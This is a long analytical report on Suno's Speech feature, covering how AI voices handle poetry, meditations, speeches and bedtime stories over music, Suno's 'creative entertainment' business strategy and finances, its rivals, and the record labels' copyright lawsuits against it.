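A poem's metre, its pattern of stressed and unstressed syllables, often conflicts with ordinary speech. Wordsworth's "I wandered lonely as a cloud" has four beats, and in strict metre the third falls on "as", which people don't normally stress in conversation. A voice that follows the metre exactly sounds like a child reciting in class, while one that ignores it makes the line sound like prose. Good readers do something in between, which varies from line to line.

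Line breaks cause a similar problem. Robert Browning rhymes "wall" with "call" at the start of "My Last Duchess", but the sentence runs straight on from "I call" to "That piece a wonder". Stopping at every line end splits the sentence awkwardly, while following only the punctuation makes the rhyme hard to hear. Actors often lengthen the last word slightly without stopping. A model trained mostly on prose has had few examples of this to learn from, and it may treat each line break as a full stop or ignore it.

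Older poems can also contain rhymes that no longer work. Shakespeare rhymed "wind", meaning moving air, with "unkind". Most modern readers pronounce "wind" the usual way and lose the rhyme, but either pronunciation is defensible, and a user may want to choose. Respelling the word in the script might help if Speech, like many text-to-speech programs, bases pronunciation on spelling.

The music adds another difficulty. At 130 words a minute and an average of 1.3 syllables a word, the voice speaks 169 syllables a minute. A strictly iambic poem stresses every second syllable, which gives about 85 beats a minute, an ordinary tempo for a slow song. The simplest way to fit the voice to the music is therefore to put each stressed syllable on a drum beat, but the result would be close to rap. Some poets would like that, but it would not suit a user who asked for a quiet reading over a cello.

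This may be why narration over Suno's older song models so often slid into singing, as *Make Suno AI Speak Not Sing* warned. Suno designed Speech for the spoken voice, so it should do this less. Free verse, which has no regular metre, would be the safest first test, and a ballad with a strong beat would be a better one.

When the user supplies only an idea, the system has to write the poem as well, and most listeners would probably be content with the result. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed 1,634 people ten poems each. Five were by a well-known poet, and ChatGPT 3.5 had written the other five in that poet's style. Participants correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or AI 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, 696 people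 rated poems on qualities such as rhythm and beauty, and tended to rate the AI's poems higher. They gave lower ratings to poems they believed came from AI.

Porter and Machery thought that the AI poems did well because they were simpler. Their participants were not experts and sometimes mistook a difficult human poem for AI nonsense. Simplicity should help even more when people hear a poem, because they can't go back over a hard line. But the participants read the poems on a screen, so the experiments didn't test how people judge poems read by an AI voice. The AI poems also came from ChatGPT 3.5, which was far weaker than the language models available when Speech came out.

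None of this helps someone who has written a poem for a friend's funeral. The family will value the poem because of who wrote it, and would forgive a clumsy rhyme, but perhaps not a synthetic voice that reads the last line cheerfully. A poem of about a minute is at least short enough for the writer to listen to the whole track several times before anyone else hears it.

### Meditations

Brody mentioned meditations without giving an example. A guided meditation usually consists of short instructions, such as to notice the breath or relax the shoulders, with pauses for the listener to follow them. The user has to supply the instructions or let the system write them, then ask for a calm voice and unobtrusive music.

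A 15-second pause in speech is harder for the model to generate than the words, because it has to keep the music going without speech and then bring back the same voice at the right moment. In a model that generates sound in short slices, the voice has to stay absent for many slices in a row. With slices of 80 milliseconds, the length StepFun uses in StepAudio 3 Gen, a 15-second pause takes about 188 of them.

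A deliberately crude model shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that the voice has the same small chance q of resuming in every slice, regardless of how long it has been silent. The average pause is then:

average pause = 0.08 / q seconds

For pauses to average 15 seconds, q has to be about 0.0053, or one in 188. But individual pauses would vary widely, with about 28 per cent lasting less than 5 seconds and about 14 per cent more than 30. In a meditation with 24 pauses, about seven would leave the listener hardly any time to breathe, and about three would be long enough to make the listener wonder whether the track had finished.

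Real models can take into account how long a silence has lasted, so they should do better than this. But they still need examples of long silences to learn from, and speech recordings for machine learning often come in short pieces. The earnings calls that Suno's founders helped to publish at Kensho, for instance, were cut into slices of 5 to 15 seconds, too short to hold two sentences separated by a 15-second silence. Brody's joke about "*very* dramatic" pauses suggests that the timing in Speech was still imprecise at launch.

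Other software avoids the problem by letting users set the silence themselves. Adobe's *Add pauses to the speech text* (2025) explains how to do this in Generate Speech, the company's beta text-to-speech feature. The user places the cursor in the script, selects "Add pause" and chooses its length. This makes it easy to add a pause of exactly 15 seconds, but the user then has to find music and mix it in separately.

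Suno announced no control for setting pauses in Speech. Users could try writing "pause for fifteen seconds" in the script, but the voice might read the instruction aloud. People who make songs with Suno put instructions in square brackets, such as a tag for a verse or a whispered vocal. *Suno Guide* warns that Suno has published no advice on how these tags behave in v6, and Suno didn't mention them in its announcements of Speech.

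Music for a meditation has to stay unobtrusive for minutes at a time, whereas songs repeat a chorus, add instruments and build to an ending. A model trained mainly on songs might start a solo during six minutes with little speech. It might also fill the gap with humming or stray words, since Bark tended to depart from its script. Listeners might not notice a hum, but an unexpected word after ten seconds of quiet would startle them.

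Brody did not claim that these tracks reduce stress or help people sleep. There is good evidence that music can help with stress. *Effects of music interventions on stress-related outcomes* (De Witte, Spruit and colleagues, 2020) combined 104 randomised trials with 9,617 participants. Music had a small to medium effect on physical signs of stress, such as heart rate, and a medium effect on feelings such as anxiety. The soundtrack of a meditation might therefore calm people even if the words were bland.

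A trial of Speech meditations would need a group that heard only the music, because comparing the full track with silence wouldn't show whether the AI's instructions helped. Another group could hear a human teacher read the same script over the same music, which would show whether the synthetic voice made a difference.

Until Speech handles long pauses reliably, the practical solution is to make each instruction as a separate track and go back to assembling the recording by hand in other software, with silences between the tracks.

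### Speeches

Brody wrote about "pep talks", Suno about hype speeches, and Europa Press about motivational talks. All three terms describe a short speech to an audience that already agrees with the speaker. The user might be a coach who wants to amuse a team before a match, or someone nervous about a job interview. The user supplies the words, or just the occasion, and asks for an energetic voice with loud drums.

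Emphasis matters more in speeches than in the other uses because it changes the meaning. In "We can still win this", stressing "we" dismisses the other team, stressing "can" answers someone's doubts, and stressing "still" concedes that the match is going badly. The coach knows which stress is right, but the model may receive only the words. Rewriting the line is probably more reliable than describing the stress. For example, "They think it's over, but we can still win this" leaves much less room to stress the wrong word.

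A speech also has to build, so the voice and drums can't start at full strength. A user who types only "epic and intense" may get two minutes at the same volume. It would make more sense to describe how the track should change, for example from a quiet opening with a single drum to the full band for the last few lines. Users will have to try this to find out how closely Speech follows such a description.

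The timing of the climax depends on the music's structure. Popular music often changes after eight bars, which last 16 seconds at 120 beats a minute with four beats to a bar. A voice at 130 words a minute says about 35 words in that time. If the best line of a speech comes 50 words in, a drum pattern that changes after 35 words will peak too early. Joint generation could help more here than in most of the other uses, if Speech has learned to stretch a pause or add a bar so that the music peaks at the best line.

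Loud drums can also make the words hard to understand. Cymbals are strong in the high frequencies that distinguish consonants such as "s", "f" and "t", so a listener may hear the vowels but miss the consonants. This matters little for "Let's go!" but could spoil a joke about a particular player.

For a pep talk, the evidence on background music is fairly encouraging. *The impact of background music on adult listeners* (Kämpfe, Sedlmeier and Renkewitz, 2011) combined earlier experiments and found no overall effect, because benefits and harms cancelled out. Music interfered with reading and slightly impaired memory, but it improved people's emotional reactions and their performance in sport. Most of these experiments had people do something else while music played, so they are better evidence about the music than about a voice speaking over it.

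Music's effect on persuasion depends on how closely people are paying attention. In *Consumer response to television commercials* (1986), Park and Young found that background music improved viewers' opinion of a brand when they had little interest in the message, but distracted viewers who were concentrating on information about the product. A speech that asks a committee for money and uses figures to justify the request would probably work better without stadium drums.

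Many people who give speeches would want to use their own voice, but it isn't clear whether Speech allows this. Andhrajyothy described the feature as adding pleasant music to what users say, which might lead readers to expect that they can upload a recording. Brody described typing a text, but he also wrote that the staff had given "ordinary voice notes" epic scores, and he didn't say whether they had kept the original voices. Suno's iPhone app already accepts recordings from Apple's Voice Memos as the starting point for a song, so keeping the speaker's voice seems technically possible.

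Suno hasn't announced that its Voices feature works with Speech, so users may not be able to generate speech in their own voices. This matters little for a joke, but wedding guests want to hear the bride's sister, and a stranger's voice reading her speech would be a poor substitute, even with well-timed music. Some users might prefer a famous coach's voice, which raises both legal and technical questions.

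### Text messages and grocery lists

Suno's lighter examples, such as the dramatic readings of friends' texts, are much less demanding for the model. In its release note, Suno also suggests ASMR grocery lists. ASMR (autonomous sensory meridian response) is a pleasant tingling that some people feel when they hear soft sounds such as whispering or tapping.

A dramatic reading is funny because the message is trivial and the performance is grand. A 15-word text about being late for dinner lasts only seven seconds at 130 words a minute, which is barely enough time for orchestral music to build, so the track needs a long introduction, solemn pauses and probably a big ending. Most faults that would damage a poem are harmless here. The user can send the result to the friend who wrote the text and will therefore understand it. Posting it publicly would be less considerate, and the friend may own the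 copyright in the words.

Whispering is technically harder than it seems. The vocal cords don't vibrate, so a whisper has no musical pitch and is mostly faint, breathy noise. A codec that discards fine detail can turn that noise into a hiss, and even quiet music can cover it. But someone who asks for a whispered shopping list will probably tolerate some flaws.

Brody described these uses as an extension of the songs people already make for birthdays, weddings, worship and private jokes. The comparison seems fair for jokes, since pasting in a text message is quicker than writing lyrics. Speech may also compete with Suno's own songs, because a user who wants to tease a friend about being late can now choose between a ballad and a tragic monologue.

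### Children's stories

Suno promoted bedtime stories most, mentioning them in both Brody's post and the release note. A parent can add details that a published book wouldn't have, such as the child's name, a lost toy or the neighbours' cat.

Most stories have more than one speaker. In the story of Ellie, the hedgehog who can't sleep, the narrator might need a small voice for Ellie and a deep one for an owl, and each has to stay the same for nearly five minutes. Suno hasn't said whether users can give characters different voices, though Brody mentioned describing "the voice", in the singular. StepAudio 3 Gen's prompt has a separate part for the speakers. A single narrator who changes tone for each character, as a parent would, may be enough.

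Stories also often don't indicate how a line should sound until after it has begun. In "'Who's there?' whispered the owl", "whispered" comes after the words it applies to. An experienced reader looks ahead, and Speech could do the same because it has the whole script from the start. If it didn't, it could read the owl's question too loudly for the narration that follows.

The voice and music should also stay calm throughout, unlike in a speech. A parent sets the volume during the quiet opening, and a later rise of 10 decibels would sound roughly twice as loud. Even a beautiful piano piece might wake the listener if it builds towards the moment Ellie falls asleep. It would be safer to ask for music with no climax and a voice that gradually slows down.

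Small children often want the same story every night. A saved track repeats it exactly, which a tired parent may not manage, but it also repeats any mistakes, so the whole track is worth checking before a child hears it. If getting a story without mistakes takes nearly three attempts, as in the earlier invented example, listening to them all in full would take about 13 minutes. Reading the story aloud takes less than five, so making a track saves time only if the family plays it repeatedly.

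The strongest argument for these tracks is that children seem to care about stories that include them. In *Reading personalized books with preschool children enhances their word acquisition*, Kucirkova, Messer and Sheehy (2014) gave 18 children a picture book with only some sections personalized to each child, and the children learned new words better from those sections. The study was very small and used a printed book that an adult read aloud, so it supports personalizing stories but doesn't show that an AI narrator would have the same effect.

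Parents could also write a story with those details, or have a language model write it, and still read it aloud themselves. Speech adds the performance and the piano, and the performance might replace the parent's reading.

Xu, Aubele and colleagues (2022) tested how well children understand a story when software reads it instead of an adult. In *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement*, they randomly divided 117 children aged three to six into four groups. Some heard the story from an adult and others from a conversational program. In half the groups, the reader also stopped to ask questions and talk about the story. Children understood the story better with these conversations, and the benefit was similar whether they talked with the adult or the program.

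Speech makes a fixed recording that can't ask what Ellie should try next or respond when the child has a question about owls, so it resembles the groups without conversation. The result suggests that parents should worry less about the synthetic voice than about the lack of conversation, which they could provide by listening with the child and pausing the track to talk. If they start the story and leave the room, the child gets something closer to an audiobook.

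How much this matters depends on what the track replaces. When a parent is working late, a story they made that afternoon may be better than no story, and the child may like knowing who made it. If it gradually replaces reading together, the child loses conversation and time with a book. Xu and colleagues measured understanding and engagement around a story, so their experiment can't show how a family's habits change over months.

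Unsuitable content is a more immediate concern when the parent supplies only an idea, because the system then invents the plot. A fox that seems harmless to an adult may frighten a three-year-old. The soundtrack can also make innocent words sound ominous, for example if low strings play under "Ellie heard a noise". Supplying a finished script removes most of the uncertainty about the plot, but the parent still has to listen to the music.

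Young children may not make these tracks themselves, because Suno's *Minimum Age* bars anyone under 13 from opening an account or using the features. The limit is higher in countries where people must be older to consent to the processing of their data, and it varies from 13 to 16 within the European Union. A version of Suno's terms from before the company changed them in September 2026, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, also required teenagers under 18 to have the express consent of a parent or guardian.

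The age page doesn't cover a five-year-old who listens to a story on a parent's phone. Presumably the parent is the user and the child is the audience, so the family can play the story. Letting the child dictate the next story into the app is harder to reconcile with the rule, even though the child might enjoy making up the story most. The parent can still ask the child for ideas and type them in.

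## What Suno means by "creative entertainment", and how far music remains the core

A parent who makes a story about Ellie the hedgehog probably won't sell it or post it. Suno's managers believe most people use the app this way, and they had a name for this kind of use well before Speech came out.

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase goes back at least to 7 November 2025, when Shulman appeared on the technology talk show TBPN. According to TBPN Digest's summary of the interview, *AI music is 'come for the gimmick, stay for the joy'* (2025), "creative entertainment" was Suno's internal label for what most of its users were doing. These users loved music but had never made any. They might try the app as a novelty, perhaps to make a country song about a colleague, and then keep using it because they enjoyed making songs.

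"The future is creative entertainment," Shulman wrote on LinkedIn three months later, on 25 February 2026, in a post quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno: We've hit 2M paid subscribers and $300M annual revenue*. He blamed "endless scrolling and passive consumption" for flattening culture.

He gave his fullest explanation on Sequoia Capital's podcast, some time after the release of Voices. He said people cook at home, even though a restaurant would serve them a better meal, because they enjoy both cooking and eating what they made. He put Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the same category because he likes building small programs that only he will use. He expected many more products of this kind within 10 or 20 years.

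The venture capital firm Union Square Ventures credited Shulman with the phrase when it announced its investment in Suno in 2026. The firm contrasted Suno with YouTube and TikTok, where people often post to gain an audience or income, and mentioned AI images and home-made games as signs of the same trend. It gave no figures on why people use Suno, and its shares in Suno will be worth more if the product turns out to be the first of a large new category and not just a popular song generator.

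In October, Brody used "creative entertainment" in the same sense but extended Suno's work in it beyond music. Shulman had predicted that creative entertainment would spread to other fields, but he had not announced that Suno would build products for them. In the same podcast, he described "we're just a music company" as one of Suno's values. Brody listed stories and art alongside music as things people enjoy making, then introduced a product for stories.

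### Professional tools and passive streaming

A film editor who needs 30 seconds of music by Friday wants a tool that is quick, cheap and predictable. Someone making a song for fun may happily spend a whole evening on it, and a strange result can be the best part. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that he had made two songs with his five-year-old the day before, and that they meant a lot to him even though 99.999 per cent of the planet would have no interest in hearing them.

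His main evidence for the contrast with streaming is that 90 per cent of the people who use Suno on any given day create something. On a service like Spotify, nearly everyone only listens. The figure comes from Suno and is a share of users, not of time spent, so someone who makes one song in a minute and then listens for an hour counts as a creator. It also includes anyone who generates songs to sell.

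The amount of music is better evidence that people make songs without expecting many listeners. Lazarus (2026) reported in *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music* that users generate 7 million tracks a day. At three minutes each, that is about 40 years of music every day, and most of it can only have a tiny audience.

Some users want a large audience. Christopher Townsend, a rapper in Mississippi, used Suno to create a fictional gospel singer called Solomon Ray, whose songs reached the Billboard charts, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. In *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore* (2026), Shulman promised artists a more direct way to release songs they make with the new models, which he said Suno's community had long wanted.

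Suno also gives people reasons to listen. Its users can play songs through their car's dashboard and follow other users, who can publish albums. C.C. Gong, who works for Menlo Ventures, another of Suno's investors, wrote in February that she had moved most of her listening from Spotify to Suno. In a profile for Contrary Research, Tianshi describes Suno as trying to combine creation, streaming and social media in one platform. "Creative entertainment" is therefore a better description of why most people use Suno than of everything it offers.

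### The business argument

Suno's case for expanding beyond songs has four steps:

1. Professionals are a small minority of Suno's users.
2. Everyone else pays at about the same rate, so most of the revenue comes from them.
3. They pay because they enjoy making things, and may cancel when they run out of ideas.
4. More kinds of things to make will give them more reasons to come back and keep subscribing.

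Shulman himself made the first two points and the first half of the third. The rest is an inference from how he and Brody presented Speech.

In the November 2025 interview, Shulman said professional creators made up a mid-single-digit percentage of users, TBPN Digest reported. If the share is 5 per cent and professionals subscribe at the same rate as other users, they account for about 100,000 of Suno's 2 million subscribers. No newer figure seems to be public.

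The table shows the main financial figures by date. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so $300 million means about $25 million a month. The November and February revenue figures come from Music Business Worldwide, and November's subscriber count comes from a Billboard article carried by Radio X. The June valuation comes from Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026), and the July figures come from Lazarus.

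| Date | Annualised revenue | Paying subscribers | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $200 million | 1 million | $2.45 billion |
| February 2026 | $300 million | 2 million | no new figure |
| June 2026 | no new figure | no new figure | $5.4 billion |
| July 2026 | $300 million | 2 million | $5.4 billion |

The July revenue and subscriber figures match February's exactly, so Lazarus was probably repeating them. Suno doesn't seem to have published newer figures by early December, so no public revenue figure covers the period since Speech came out.

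Amy Wu Martin, who led Menlo Ventures' investment in Suno in late 2025, told Lazarus that the company had grown fourfold since then, but the public figures show revenue rising by half and subscribers doubling. She may have had newer numbers or meant another measure, such as songs generated. She attributes the growth to "single-player creation and consumption", meaning that people make things for themselves because AI has made it so easy. She knows the habit first-hand from making songs for her son, but she has also invested a great deal of her firm's money in Suno.

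Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion, 18 times its annualised revenue. That valuation depends on a lot of future growth, which Suno can promise more easily in "consumer entertainment" than in songs for occasions such as birthdays.

Suno's revenue also seems to depend disproportionately on its keenest customers, those on the Premier plan. Dividing $300 million a year by 2 million subscribers gives $12.50 each a month, more than the Pro plan cost. If all the revenue came from subscriptions at American prices, between 12.5 and 28 per cent of subscribers must have had the Premier plan, depending on how many paid annually. They would have brought in between 30 and 54 per cent of the revenue. Many are probably hobbyists, but they pay up to $30 a month for a plan that includes a music workstation, so bedtime stories may do little to keep them.

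Suno seems to have trouble keeping subscribers. According to the Billboard article on Radio X, Suno told investors in a pitch that only about 25 per cent of subscribers remained after 30 days, and that weekly retention was 78 per cent for subscribers and 39 per cent for all users.

If three-quarters of all subscribers left every month, Suno would need 1.5 million new ones a month to stay at 2 million. That seems implausible, so the figure probably describes new subscribers, many of whom may pay for one month, make a wedding song and cancel. Longer-term subscribers presumably cancel at a much lower rate.

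This is the best argument for Speech as a business. A subscriber who has finished the wedding song might stay another month to make a speech or a meditation. But if existing subscribers make stories with credits they would otherwise have used on songs, Suno earns nothing extra.

Suno could test whether Speech affects cancellations by promoting it to a random half of new subscribers and comparing how many in each half cancel. Comparing people who tried Speech with people who didn't would be misleading, because the most enthusiastic users tend to try everything. Outsiders have much less evidence. *Suno Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* recorded 5,883 new ratings in the American App Store in the week before 6 November, which suggests the app was still attracting plenty of attention but not that Speech was the reason.

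### Consumers before companies

Advertising agencies have asked Suno for campaign music, and Shulman has turned them down. He called the jingle business "probably a side project", according to TBPN Digest's *'We're a consumer entertainment company, not an AI lab'* (2026), a summary of a 26 March interview. He wanted to change how ordinary people entertain themselves and saw less value in making professionals slightly faster.

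Shulman also had a competitive reason. The big AI companies are fighting over business software, where money and computing power matter a lot, and he thought these mattered less in music. He wasn't entirely sure, and said that one day a week he woke up wondering what he was missing.

Selling to consumers has drawbacks. They can cancel after one song, whereas an agency might sign a one-year contract. Consumers are also less patient with faults, as Shulman told Sequoia Capital, because they use the product for fun and usually pay for it themselves. It is therefore a little surprising that Suno gave everyone a beta in which accents shifted.

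Companies could use speech for radio advertisements and training videos, but Suno promoted it with jokes and bedtime stories. This fits Shulman's policy, and mistakes such as a misplaced Australian accent matter much less in a joke or bedtime story than in an advertisement.

The clearest example of what Suno wants people to do with its app is the extension for Apple's iMessage that it released in July 2026. A user types lyrics or records their voice, picks a style and sends the finished song in the conversation. The recipient can listen to it there and reply with a song of their own.

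These songs have an audience, though it may be just one person, so Wu Martin's phrase "single-player" doesn't fit them well. Shulman seems more interested in people making things together. He told Sequoia Capital that he might one day send a friend a song template, which the friend would change and send back. In March he said that nearly a quarter of the songs on Suno were covers, remixes or other reworkings of existing Suno songs. The messages also help the business, because each one may introduce the app to someone new.

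Holt (2026), in *Suno brings its gen AI music gunk to iMessage*, suggested singing a silly song in a voice note instead. This is fair because a voice note is free and the friend hears a familiar voice. But many people are too shy to sing even to a friend, and Suno hopes to reach them.

### Is prompting creative?

Shulman's best-known remark about making music predates the phrase "creative entertainment". "It's not really enjoyable to make music now," he said on the podcast 20VC in January 2025, arguing that it takes too much time and practice to master an instrument or production software. MusicRadar reported the remark on 17 January, according to the references in *Suno (platform)*. A year and a half later, *'It's not really enjoyable to make music now'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) still called it "a faux pas with serious ramifications".

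Shulman has since told Billboard, "I really wish I had chosen different words," in an interview summarised in Music In Africa's *Suno CEO revises comments on music creation, outlines AI platform plans*. He added that he had a lot of respect for music, but didn't explain what he should have said.

If he meant the remark about everyone, his own experience contradicts it. He plays almost every day, and he told Sequoia Capital that some of his fondest memories were of making music with friends, including at band practice. He may have meant only that the first years of learning an instrument are frustrating and most people give up before it becomes fun. In that case, Suno would offer some of the pleasure without the years of practice. Many musicians would reply that practice is part of the pleasure, and that nobody feels the same pride in a piece they didn't have to learn.

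Terrence O'Brien, an editor at The Verge, was insulted by Shulman's description of using Suno as "really active" music creation, and responded in *No, typing an AI prompt is not 'really active' music creation*. When someone types a short description and gets a whole song, the software determines the melody, the chords and every note, so the user does roughly what a customer does when commissioning a song. Wu Martin's account supports O'Brien, since she praised Suno partly because she could make something "super easy" in a single attempt.

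Suno says that "the best music starts with a human" and that its tools amplify a person's instinct, taste and feeling, in a statement quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v5.5 AI model with voice capture and personalization features*. WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (2026) describes Shulman and a Suno researcher working on a song in the company's studio, where the flute line sounded promising but the percussion needed work. Record producers often make judgements like these, and few people would deny that producers are creative.

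Jeff Kaiser makes a stronger case than the company does. In Hypebot's *I Waited 30 Years to Hear My Songs* (2026), he writes that he had written lyrics in a notebook for nearly thirty years but couldn't play an instrument. His first prompt asked for a slow country song with a male singer and an acoustic guitar. He liked the result but wanted something closer to what he had imagined, so he spent most of the afternoon generating new versions.

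Two of Kaiser's early songs took dozens of attempts. He spent nine months asking chatbots to help him describe sounds, then learned from a seven-page guide to be specific about the voice, the recording and what he didn't want. "Suno isn't hard to use — it's hard to aim," he writes. By August 2026 he had made 26 songs.

Kaiser wrote the words, rejected most of the music and learned a skill along the way, so it is hard to call him passive. But he is one enthusiastic user who chose to write about his experience, and he doesn't represent someone who types five words and accepts the first result. O'Brien's objection is convincing for that kind of user and much weaker for Kaiser, because how creative a user is depends on how many of the choices in the finished song are theirs.

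Speech moves some users towards Kaiser's end of the range. Someone who writes a poem and has Speech read it aloud is the author of the poem, whether or not they deserve credit for the soundtrack. Someone who types "a story about a hedgehog" has contributed much less. Both may enjoy the result, and Suno's business needs only that. Shulman invites the argument about creativity by claiming that users get more than enjoyment.

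Public praise for Suno from musicians in its Spark programme is also poor evidence of what they think. Suno announced Spark in June 2026 to give independent artists funding, mentoring and marketing. Stereogum's *$5.4B AI Music Company Suno Announces Indie Incubator* (2026) reported that the small print required participants to promote Suno and never criticise it.

### Testing the promise about music

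Brody promised that music would always be at the heart of what Suno builds, and the company's releases since then are consistent with that. In a copy of Suno's release notes stored on 23 November 2026, the latest available, the seven entries newer than Speech all concern songs or the app, and none extends Speech. The daily song challenge is the clearest example, because it invites users to roast a best friend or relive a favourite memory in a song, although Speech could do both.

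The pattern is much the same over a longer period. Of the list's 24 entries from the release of v5.5 in March to the song challenge, 23 concern songs or the app people use to make and play them. Speech is the only exception. Five entries are about Studio, which makes sense if Premier subscribers bring in as much of the revenue as the earlier calculation suggests.

The seven entries are a small sample. If each had a 1 in 24 chance of being about Speech, the chance of none in seven would be (23/24)⁷, or about 74 per cent. Even if Suno had planned to give Speech a quarter of its announcements, that chance would still be about 13 per cent. These figures are rough because releases aren't random draws. The entries suggest that Speech hadn't become one of Suno's main projects by November, but they can't rule out a big update in the spring.

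The list is also incomplete. *Suno Guide* dates the release of Visuals to 17 November, but the copy of the list stored six days later has no entry for it. An entry can represent anything from a new button to a year's work, and the list doesn't show how many engineers work on Speech, how much computing power it uses or how many people have tried it.

Suno's plans, like its release notes, suggest that music remains its core business. The Rundown AI's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* (2026) reported that the company intended to let fans pay to remix songs by major artists. Brody told Axios that the agreements behind v6 were about building new products with artists and rights holders. These commitments make it hard for Suno to move away from music, even if its managers want to.

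Brody's other claim, that Suno's vision had "always extended to other forms of human expression", has less support. Bark could generate speech in 2023, so the founders had been interested in speech. But Suno's blog index lists 39 posts from February 2024 to August 2026, and none of their titles announces a spoken-word product. The titles cover songs, musicians, funding, new managers and tools for making music.

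Speech changes the role of music inside a track. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that one of his best decisions was to make songs with lyrics when others were making background music, because a song tells a story and the human voice moves people. He said he was much less interested in music to put behind someone's YouTube video, and didn't want music to be "forever a background thing". A bedtime story over soft piano keeps the voice and the story, two of his reasons for choosing songs, but the listener is meant to follow the words, and the music is in the background by design.

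Music remained the core of Suno's business and development work in late 2026, although Suno had begun to offer Speech, a feature in which music plays a supporting part. Music could remain the core for years if Speech stays small. If Speech became popular, Brody's promise would be harder to keep, because people who come for stories may not care much about songs.

### Rivals from several directions

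ElevenLabs moved in the opposite direction, from speech to music. It first became known for text-to-speech, and in 2024 Latent Space listed it among the companies whose voices any programmer could use with a single request. In August 2025 it released Eleven Music, which generates songs and instrumental music from text. ElevenLabs promoted it for commercial work such as films, podcasts, advertisements and games, which is the kind of work Shulman turns down.

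Suno and ElevenLabs now overlap, but they suit different people. A podcast producer can generate a voice and music with ElevenLabs, arrange them on a timeline in its editor and correct one word without touching the rest. This pipeline gives professionals the control they need. A parent with ten minutes before bedtime may prefer to type one description into Suno and get a finished story. ElevenLabs has much more experience with voices, so Suno would have trouble winning on narration quality alone. Suno's advantages are the simplicity of Speech and the millions of people who already open its app for fun.

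Spotify is a threat to Suno in music. In May 2026 it announced a deal with Universal Music Group that will let subscribers make AI covers and remixes of songs by some of Universal's artists, Reuters reported. Suno, an app for making songs, is meanwhile adding listening. Spotify has a big advantage in remixes because its users already have favourite artists there, but that hardly matters for a personal song, such as one about a colleague.

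Google worries Shulman more. He told Sequoia Capital that Suno's models were "way better", but that Google would outspend his company and could probably catch up. Sacra, a research firm that studies private companies, notes that Google's Lyria RealTime can already generate music continuously as the user listens, and that OpenAI was reportedly developing a music tool in October 2025. Shulman's defence is to put more effort into the app, since a rival with an equally good model would still have to persuade people to spend time with its product.

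## Licences, lawsuits and the rights in spoken tracks

When Suno released Speech, Universal and Sony were suing it over how it had trained its music models. Warner, the third major record company, had settled and become a partner. The known lawsuits concern songs, but anyone who publishes a spoken track depends on the same company and terms. A spoken track can also involve rights that seldom arise with a made-up song, such as a poet's rights in the words or an actor's rights in a recognisable voice.

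### From lawsuit to licence

Universal Music Group, Sony Music Entertainment and Warner Music Group sued Suno in the federal court in Boston in June 2024. They alleged that it had copied their recordings without permission and used them to train its models. Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights*, a lawyer's guide for the app's users, says the companies also complained that Suno produced songs closely resembling existing ones.

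Warner settled with Suno on 25 November 2025 and agreed to license music to it. In return, Suno promised to release licensed models in 2026. Suno later signed similar partnerships with BMG and Believe, and v6 replaced its older models in September 2026.

Brody said v6 was "trained entirely from scratch", in an interview quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026). He said the training data combined material licensed from the partners with user data, and included nothing from Universal or Sony. Suno explained that "user data" meant preferences, not uploaded audio. Suno records which of the two versions of a song the user prefers.

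Suno told users in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* that they could keep their existing songs and base covers and remixes on them. A v6 cover can therefore start from a song that a retired model generated.

Universal and Sony filed a second suit against Suno on 18 September, covering 60,202 more recordings. The judge had told them that these belonged in a parallel case, not in an amended version of the first, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks AI copyright cases. Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that the labels accuse Suno of finding a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music.

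Suno's account of its user data suggests one way v6 could have picked up some of what the older models learned from Universal's and Sony's recordings without using any of the original files. Each preference compares two songs, and until September an older model had generated both, so v6 may have learned what listeners like from the older models' output. Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026) reports Suno's denial slightly differently, listing "users' creations" among the training material. Training on the songs themselves would be a more direct route, but the phrase may just loosely describe the preference data.

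### The arguments about fair use

US law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original.

Suno admits the copying in its answer to the second suit, which PayAuthors summarises in *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). It says it built its models by showing a program millions of recordings so that the program could derive statistics from them. Suno's best argument is therefore about purpose: it analysed the recordings to make new songs and didn't resell them.

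The record companies have a good reply on the amount used, since Suno copied whole recordings for a commercial product. They can also argue that Suno's deals with Warner, BMG and Believe prove there is a market for licences, and that unlicensed training deprives them of income from it. Brody may have had this argument in mind when he said it was wrong to think of the partnerships as a way of "acquiring the data to train our models".

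On 25 August 2026 Universal and Sony added a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. Suno admitted a week later that it had obtained audio from YouTube with the program YT-DLP, but disputed the companies' right to bring the claim. US law treats breaking a technical lock as a wrong in itself, so the claim could succeed even if training on the recordings was fair use.

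In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but its collection of pirated copies was not, which shows why the source of training material matters. The decision doesn't bind the court in Boston.

Suno also pleads copyright misuse, a defence against owners who use copyright to gain more control than the law allows. Suno accuses the record companies of "anticompetitive activities that extend an unlawful monopoly" over music.

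The second suit greatly increases the possible damages. For each work, US law sets damages at $750 to $30,000 in ordinary cases and up to $150,000 for wilful infringement. The table multiplies those amounts by the number of recordings, which is about 560 in the first suit.

| Award per recording | First suit | Second suit |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | $420,000 | $45 million |
| $30,000 | $16.8 million | $1.8 billion |
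| $150,000 | $84 million | $9 billion |

The last figure matches the $9 billion that Begeek reported and exceeds Suno's $5.4 billion valuation. To get that amount, Universal and Sony would have to prove wilful infringement of every recording. They also want additional penalties of up to $2,500 for each infringement.

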